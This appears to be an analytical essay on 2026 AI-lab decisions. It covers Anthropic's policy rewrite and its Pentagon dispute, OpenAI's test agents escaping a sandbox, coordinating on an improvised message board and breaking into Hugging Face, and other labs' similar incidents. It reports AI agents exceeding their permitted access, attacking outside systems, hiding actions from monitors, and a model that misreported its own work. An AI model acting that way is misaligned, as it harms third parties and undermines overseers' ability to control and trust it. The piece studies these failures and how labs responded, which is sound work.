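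The timing also fits the theory that a promise to pause becomes hard to keep when it is about to matter. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research. But it wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about the model's alignment, and it was already producing something similar voluntarily. The upper threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of research, was a more serious obstacle for a company that did not intend to pause.

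### Changes since February

Anthropic has published four minor versions since then. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

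Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the appendix on competitors. The prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, filed in October, suggests a similar position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads it as meaning that the company will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. By then Anthropic was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research.

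Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic announced in November that it might soon meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The upper threshold had looked distant when Anthropic wrote the old pledge, but it was therefore close within nine months of the pledge's removal. Anthropic also postponed a training run in November, but it did so by choice, and Amodei could set the length of the delay.

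### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Amodei wrote that Claude was already widely used there for tasks such as intelligence analysis, and he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

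Negotiations over new terms broke down that winter. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, and that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands.

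Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that the government threatened to cancel the company's contracts, label it a supply chain risk (a label normally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries) and perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to override its limits. On Thursday Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth applied the label.

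Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described a wider disagreement. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also excluded battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The drafts the two sides exchanged in February would show whether he was describing the same dispute or Anthropic's general terms of service.

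Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) compares the two laws behind the formal order of 3 March. The first concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and the second covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the order under each law in a different court, and it won on the first and lost on the second.

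In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

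On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, two to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. They did not require the government to show malice, though the dissenting judge would have. They also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

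Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic cannot take Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors may use it for other customers and that other government agencies may still buy it. Anthropic reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and the $200 million contract was worth about 1.2% of that. The prospectus lists the dispute among the risks to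 investors, who still valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it listed in November. The Pentagon itself used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed.

But in February, Anthropic could not know how limited the damage would be. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, later argued that the designation could cause the company to be excluded across the government and from commercial work, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The appeals court agreed in April that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm while the case continued. An account of the decision has to start from those fears rather than from the successful listing nine months later.

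### Was it profit?

Profit is an obvious reason for a company to drop a promise that might delay a valuable model, but not an obvious reason to refuse a large customer that is threatening to blacklist it.

The profit-driven account can still explain the refusal if accepting the Pentagon's terms would have cost Anthropic more. Suppose Anthropic's managers expected to lose the $200 million contract and saw a 50% chance of losing another $2 billion in sales, for an expected loss of $1.2 billion. Refusing was then the more profitable choice only if accepting would have driven away researchers and customers worth more than that. Nobody has published Anthropic's estimates, so the account could have explained acceptance equally well.

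OpenAI and xAI sell similar models and recruit similar researchers, yet they accepted. Refusing could be profitable for Anthropic but not for them only if Anthropic's staff and customers had chosen it partly for its principles. That is plausible, but then its reputation and identity explain much of the refusal. Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed the clash with the Pentagon among decisions that count in Anthropic's favour, though he conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions, and he does not think any of them was a scheme.

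### Safety by staying at the frontier

Anthropic's own theory is that a safety-minded lab does more good at the frontier than outside it. Other companies will build powerful AI even if one lab withdraws, but a careful lab among the leaders can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical and influence legislation. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the danger depends on how developers train and test their models and is not a fixed probability. After the White House Accord, Anthropic's position was that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark that Calvin counts against it.

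The argument depends on how Anthropic's presence affects its rivals. Suppose that four labs are equally likely to build the decisive system, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if Anthropic builds it and 20% if any of the others does. The overall risk is then 17.5%, compared with 20% without Anthropic, so Anthropic should stay. But if competition from Anthropic makes the other three hurry, and their risk rises to 24%, the overall risk is 20.5% and Anthropic should leave. Anthropic's presence reduces the overall risk only if the rivals' risk stays below about 23.3%. Nobody has measured how much competition from Anthropic raises that risk, and Anthropic's leaders have strong personal and financial reasons to think the effect is small.

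This motive is also hard to distinguish from the profit motive. Frontier models need enormous investment, and investors favour labs they expect to make money. A lab that seeks profit only to stay at the frontier will therefore look like any other company in most of its decisions.

The frontier argument predicts the policy rewrite well, because Anthropic would lose its place among the leaders if it paused alone for long. At first sight, it wrongly predicts that Anthropic would accept the Pentagon's terms. If the danger of pausing alone is that less careful labs take over, refusing military work alone carries the same danger, and two rivals did accept the terms that Anthropic rejected.

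The two commitments differ, however, in what Anthropic could lose by keeping them. It could still train leading models without the Pentagon's business. Both choices follow from the same rule, to keep safety commitments unless they endanger the company's place at the frontier. This explanation holds only if managers believed in February that Anthropic could survive the government's threats, and their internal forecasts from that week would show whether they did. Even then, the rule explains only why Anthropic could refuse without endangering its place at the frontier, not why it valued these limits enough to accept any loss for them.

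### Identity, staff and legal form

An institutional account better explains why Anthropic valued the limits. The founders had built the company around responsible AI, and Amodei justified the refusal on grounds of conscience. Anthropic also kept refusing as the consequences grew from a lost contract to a designation that an appeals court upheld, as one would expect of people acting from duty. That persistence is not conclusive evidence of duty, because by then a reversal would have embarrassed the company publicly.

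The same account predicts that Anthropic would have kept the pause pledge. The pledge was at least as much a part of its identity as the limits on military use, since Anthropic had been the first lab to publish such a policy. Karnofsky's defence also suggests that people at Anthropic expected disappointment, and the company dropped the pledge anyway. Rescuing the account would take a new assumption, such as that giving in to the Pentagon would have meant permitting something objectionable at once, whereas dropping the pledge only changed a plan for the future.

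Corporate governance scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg offer a legal version in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but in their view, Anthropic exists mainly to carry out a mission under the Trust's supervision, so it cannot easily present a controversial contract as serving that mission. Since its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI can present the same contract as income for a charitable foundation, whose initial $25 billion commitment goes to areas such as health research.

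Differences in legal form may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI answered the Pentagon differently, although their leaders' beliefs differ too. Legal form cannot explain why Anthropic kept one commitment and dropped another in the same week, because its own had not changed. Courts generally defer to directors' judgement, so the law would probably have allowed either answer in both cases.

Little is publicly known about the role of the Trust or the board in either decision. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The directors' individual votes on the rewrite and the trustees' advice are not public. It is also unclear whether either body discussed the Pentagon's ultimatum before Amodei answered it.

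The Trust has gained some influence over Risk Reports since then, but it is not the final authority. Eldar and Ørberg point out that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend its powers. Mowshowitz says that the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run Anthropic, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks the trustees look suited to good corporate governance but not specifically to AI safety. For now, the founders' beliefs probably matter more to Anthropic's decisions than the Trust does.

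On present evidence, the frontier explanation comes closest to predicting both choices, while identity explains why Anthropic drew the line at these particular uses. A threat to its supply of chips or computing power would be a harder test. Anthropic would then give up its limits on military use if it cares most about staying at the frontier, whereas a company acting from conscience would keep them and fall behind.

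## The warnings OpenAI did not act on before the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their confined environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Staff had noticed agents breaking their limits three times in the previous seven weeks. Several groups of staff each saw part of the danger, but the people leading the response did not learn enough about it in time. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, knew what they were giving up when they dropped one safety commitment and kept another.

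Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, it published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI writes in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

### Three warnings

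Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that the agents had improvised to leave notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say what the team concluded, whom it told, or whether it asked anyone to stop the work.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff to unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. The responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents in the test were using an internal service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning, but in a test of hacking ability, suspicious activity can easily look like a sign that the test is working.

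The third warning was harder to miss, because the agents' heavy use of that internal service made it fail late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI reported one of these weaknesses to the software's maker on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

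The leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it again only eight days before the incident was opened. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a software fault. Rebuilding the faulty software happened to erase the message board, but it did not address the research model that had trained while the board was in use. Copies of that model set up a new board on 8 July.

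Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had already gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Shortly after noon (UTC) on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and this time responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. A week after the attack had ended, the companies realised they were probably both investigating it. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and said its board's Safety and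 Security Committee would oversee a review (OpenAI, 2026).

### Had the warnings become normal?

The events seem at first to fit normalisation of deviance, the process Vaughan found at NASA. Agents broke their limits in May, and nobody at OpenAI connected any harm with it. When agents did so again in June, staff let the test continue. After the service failed in July, the tests resumed within three days. Mowshowitz's *What Happened* describes much the same pattern, in which OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed that particular weakness and went on training the models that had used the message board.

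But staff became less tolerant over these weeks. They let the test continue in June, suspended the hacking tests for repairs in early July and shut them down on 19 July. People who are growing used to a warning should respond less each time. There is also no sign that one group received all the warnings, as NASA's engineers did with the damaged seals. OpenAI's leaders in July had never heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it.

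A weaker form of the explanation is more plausible, in which the researchers who train and test models came to see cheating as normal over years, not in the six weeks between the first warning and the restart. Models often cheat on their tasks, and OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem found in every current frontier language model. Most of the cheating it sees is minor, such as looking up an answer on a public website, and researchers sometimes want models to find shortcuts. Someone who sees this every week could easily have classed an agent's forbidden internet use as another minor case.

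David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn and made a broader criticism in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, finding problems and then improving its safeguards, and that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. The repair and restart of early July look like a small example of the method Robinson describes. They are better evidence of a routine than of normalisation, because staff treated the failure as a problem. Staff looked for its cause close to where it had appeared, much as Cyert and March would have expected.

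### Divided responsibility, hindsight and novelty

Divided responsibility explains more of the record than normalisation does. On 5 July, two other groups inside the company already had the facts that the leaders lacked. In Allison's account of the Cuban crisis, an agent's report of a missile likewise reached CIA headquarters too late.

The nature of the problem also made it hard to know whom to tell. Agents that use a software fault to get round their limits concern both security engineers, who look for intruders and faulty software, and alignment researchers, who study why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Its planned remedies include clearer rules for when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that these points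 were not clear to everyone in June.

If divided responsibility was the problem, the on-call staff would probably have stopped the test on 27 June had they also known what the team saw in May. If the problem was normalisation, and they had come to see such behaviour as normal, the extra information would have changed little. The events of 19 July favour divided responsibility, but only weakly, because by then responders had been through the failure of 4 July and Hugging Face's announcement had put other companies on guard.

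Hindsight makes all three warnings look clearer than they were. Outsiders know about the alert of 27 June because of what followed, and they don't know how many similar alerts were harmless. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if the alert was one of 200 that month and the other 199 were harmless, but a much worse one if there were only five. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because the responders already had evidence that someone had taken control of an internal service during a hacking test. That was enough reason to ask whether the agents would try again.

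The list of early signs may also be incomplete. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that a coalition of AI researchers said in September it had evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked a popular software service in May. If the coalition is right, agents had already harmed an outside company around the time of the first warning.

OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. Outside experts partly agree that it was new. Woodward, whom Scientific American consulted, said that the agent had not invented a new method of hacking, but he was struck by its ability to combine several weaknesses and keep going into a live system. He thought that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless". Booth adds that researchers had worried for years about losing control of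 an AI system in this way.

In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former employee who spent four years on safety at OpenAI writes that Anthropic and Meta had not noticed their own models' break-ins until OpenAI's became public. Novelty is a good explanation for failing to notice such behaviour, since three labs with different managers all failed in this way at some point. But OpenAI's staff did notice it, repeatedly, and the tests carried on. Novelty may have led them to underestimate what they saw, though it cannot explain why the information did not reach the people deciding what to do.

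### Was speed worth more than monitoring?

All of these explanations assume that OpenAI's leaders wanted to hear about such problems. A rational-actor account can instead assume that management knew its monitoring was thin and preferred to spend the time and money on releasing models.

The best evidence that OpenAI did not act on warnings comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures as a result. Reporters saw messages from the exchange, which makes this stronger evidence than memories gathered after the intrusion.

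Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Independent researchers said they had found ways to read employees' internal messages, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of a security firm, thinks the company "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure".

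Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, responded that the company is committed to safety, has internal channels for reporting concerns and acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers reported. He also said that OpenAI recognises "a need to move faster" on security. The researchers disagree with him about how quickly OpenAI acted, and the dates of their messages and the repairs could show who is right.

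The e-mails show that executives put speed first when somebody asked them to choose. Whether that was sensible depends on what they believed. Suppose OpenAI loses 1 unit by stopping a test for a day and 200 units from a break-in at another company. If a day's investigation would prevent the break-in, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. After agents had ignored their limits in May and June, a well-informed manager could hardly have estimated the chance to be much lower. Either OpenAI valued a day of testing far more highly than this example assumes, or the people deciding did not have the facts.

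The on-call engineer's interests may also have differed from OpenAI's. An engineer who interrupts an important test over a false alarm has to explain it to colleagues, whereas the company bears nearly all the harm from a break-in. The engineer could therefore act rationally by letting the test run even when OpenAI would be better off stopping it. OpenAI has since reversed the default for its most severe alerts and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

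The pressure to release models on time also explains some of these tests better than others. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, but the research model, which was never going on sale, did most of the damage. A launch date could still have made everyone hurry, for instance if both models shared staff and machines, but it is a less direct reason for letting the research model continue.

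OpenAI's choice of what to monitor is also hard to explain as a rational calculation. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans. It used this software on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests in which the intrusion began. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in those tests to find out what the models could do. A company that wanted the most protection for a limited budget would probably have monitored those tests first.

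OpenAI had tested the environment that confined the agents, and anyone who thought it secure would have seen less need to monitor what happened inside. But by late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet from somewhere they should not have been able to. Any managers who still thought the environment secure held a belief that their colleagues had reason to doubt. A simpler explanation for the gap in monitoring is that OpenAI had built its monitoring mainly for internal coding, where staff used frontier models most, and had not yet extended it. Management's preference for speed may explain why nobody hurried to do so.

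OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This shows that monitoring the tests could have made a difference, but the claim may overstate what the July system could have done, because OpenAI improved the software's ability to detect this kind of behaviour during its investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

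### Did OpenAI's own framework require a halt?

Critics soon argued that OpenAI should not have needed an on-call engineer to make the decision. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) sets out their case. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if the model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

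Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading supported this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the intrusion did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

Johnson also identified the best counterargument, which is that the definition covers unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the agents used may not have included the most serious kind. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. OpenAI published that report a month later and mentioned the framework in it, but did not say whether the research model was Critical.

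The critics' argument depends on what the agents did to Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not know about until 20 July. The argument is therefore strong for a halt after that date but weaker for one before the intrusion. By 6 July, OpenAI knew that agents in a test had exploited an unknown flaw in software that other companies also use. One such flaw falls short of "many well-defended systems", but it was a good reason to ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent opinion. OpenAI describes how its governance bodies reviewed the later investigation and repairs, but mentions no such review between 5 and 7 July.

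Even declaring the model Critical might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI had promised to halt development in that case, but the agents escaped during tests, and a lab could reasonably argue that it must keep testing a dangerous model to learn what safeguards it needs.

An older dispute has more bearing on the weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI already rated GPT-5.6 "High" for hacking, one level below Critical. For models with that rating, the framework includes safeguards against a model deceiving or disobeying its developers during large-scale use inside the company. In February, critics said OpenAI had left out these safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that they applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do so. Johnson now says the model that attacked Hugging Face plainly could do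 so, and asks where the safeguards are now.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board during the period that outside investigators examined. OpenAI could argue that this was not large-scale use, because only a few of its staff worked with the research model, but a rule written with human users in mind is hard to apply to agents. The episode also shows how a framework can fail without anyone breaking it. In early July the people with the relevant evidence were repairing a server, and the framework's strictest promise takes effect only once OpenAI concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

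### Records that would settle the matter

The internal team's messages from late May would be the most useful evidence. If they went no further than the team's manager, the failure was one of communication. If they reached the people who later led the July response, those leaders either forgot the warning or did not believe it, and divided responsibility becomes a much weaker explanation.

The incident log for 27 June should record how severe the responders thought the alert was, which earlier alerts they compared it with, and whether the person on call could stop a test without permission. If a responder wrote that agents "always do this", that would be good evidence of normalisation. A note that the decision belonged to a research team nobody could reach on a Saturday would instead support the explanation that responsibility was divided.

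The restart on 7 July needs a separate record of who approved it, any objections, and the launch schedule at the time. It would matter a great deal whether anyone asked an alignment researcher why the agents had attacked the service.

Testing the claim that OpenAI valued speed over safety would require the two employees' full exchange with the executives, including its dates, and any proposal to extend monitoring to the hacking tests. If managers saw an estimate of the cost and rejected such a proposal because of a launch date, the rational-actor account would be considerably stronger. If nobody made such a proposal, routine would better explain the gap in monitoring.

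The outside investigators could not settle these questions. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period began on the day the tests restarted, after all three warnings. The former employee who wrote in DT Next credits OpenAI with commissioning the investigation and publishing its findings, but finds the limited period frustrating. He also repeats an allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that the company pressed employees to limit an inquiry into a different incident.

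State officials may obtain more information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

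## How OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google responded to similar incidents in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, other labs checked whether their own models had entered outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three cases within three days and a fourth later. Meta blamed one case on a contractor's error, and Google confirmed one after a press report. Each lab had to decide how much work to stop and what to tell the public.

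| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it came to light | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI later matched the stolen credentials to its own tests | Staff searched old test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Meta noticed only after OpenAI's disclosure | Press report |
| Time to disclosure | 1 day after making the link, 8 days after the attack ended | 6 days after finding the first three cases, 3 to 4 months after the earliest of them | Public by 6 August; date of incident unclear | Unclear |
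| Who or what was blamed | Its own monitoring and containment, and the models' tendency to cheat | At first mainly a misunderstanding with a testing partner, later also the models' behaviour | A contractor's error | Unclear |
| What was paused | Some tool use after the intrusion; some training for two weeks; one large run until 28 August; most frontier work until 1 October | Hacking tests from 23 July; riskier training environments for several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
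| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, a 30-minute rule for serious alerts | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, rules for outside testers | Unclear | Unclear |

Most of the comparison has to be between OpenAI and Anthropic, because there is no firm evidence on the points marked "Unclear". Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), a misconfigured sandbox (the confined environment for a test) gave Meta's Spark model internet access, and the model then exploited flaws in a connected service.

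OpenAI disclosed its incident sooner than Anthropic, counting from either the break-in or its discovery, but it had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. In Anthropic's case, neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026)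 reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. It released GPT-6 Astra that month.

The next pause followed a less harmful incident. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That was faster than in July, when responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests, but it still seems slower than OpenAI's new 30-minute rule allows. The rule covers only the most serious alerts, so whether staff broke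 it depends on how OpenAI had classed this one.

On 25 September OpenAI said it was stopping training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, which the company said was "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September, though OpenAI may have stopped the single run first and the wider work later.

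During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used before it restarted training. Outsiders had not confirmed that the environment was secure. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

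### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. In internal tests, Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It was also less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the greater risk of unauthorised actions. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

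In 2024, OpenAI's safety staff could not get the launch of GPT-4o postponed by even a few days. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of test results, which is good evidence against the idea that its safety tests are only for show. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so customers lost only an improvement to a model they had just received.

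### Anthropic's search and its quieter pause

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Staff identified the first three incidents on 24 July and told the affected organisations and the testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

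The prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic attributed this error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, though it said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasted them with OpenAI's.

Anthropic later withdrew part of that judgement, concluding in a longer assessment that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also admitted that its July search had missed some transcripts with internet access. It found them while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth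 incident, from January. Staff then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic argued in a risk report published on 14 August 2026 that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it kept to its safeguards. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the move a "script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

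Anthropic had also paused some training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models "for several weeks". Most of this training had resumed by then, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. The company had also slowed some work before the July disclosures. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and in the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Counting only the pauses that labs announced at the time would therefore exaggerate the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

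### Eight explanations for four labs

Four cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Any of eight factors might explain the differences: the severity of the incident, legal exposure, a planned share listing, the size of the lab's lead, the strength of its safety staff, its reporting lines, its earlier commitments and pressure from employees. Suppose that two labs responded strongly and two weakly. A factor that splits the labs into two pairs at random has a 1 in 6 chance of matching that split in the expected direction. If eight such factors are independent, the chance that at least one matches by luck is about 77%.

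The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. OpenAI had the most serious incident, had promised in writing to halt at a certain level of danger, and had lost a series of safety leaders, so any of these could explain its larger pauses. Comparing one lab's decisions from month to month is more informative, because its owners, leaders and policies stay roughly the same.

### Do incentives account for the differences?

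The difference in severity may explain why OpenAI stopped more work than Anthropic. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment and worked together in large numbers. Anthropic's models each acted alone, using basic techniques and a connection that somebody had left open.

Severity explains the differences between OpenAI's own responses less well. The September incident did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet it led to a broader stop. A rational lab could still have reacted this way, because it would act on the chance of future harm, and an agent getting out a few weeks after a security overhaul suggests that the overhaul was inadequate.

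The pauses may not have set the labs back much either. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months while its research is stopped, so the lab later makes up much of the lost time. Under Gan's assumptions, a complete two-week halt at the start of the 18-month takeoff period would delay its end by only about five days, while a halt near the end would delay it by almost the full two weeks. OpenAI's pause in August was only partial. Its new monitoring may well be a greater burden over time, since it adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers.

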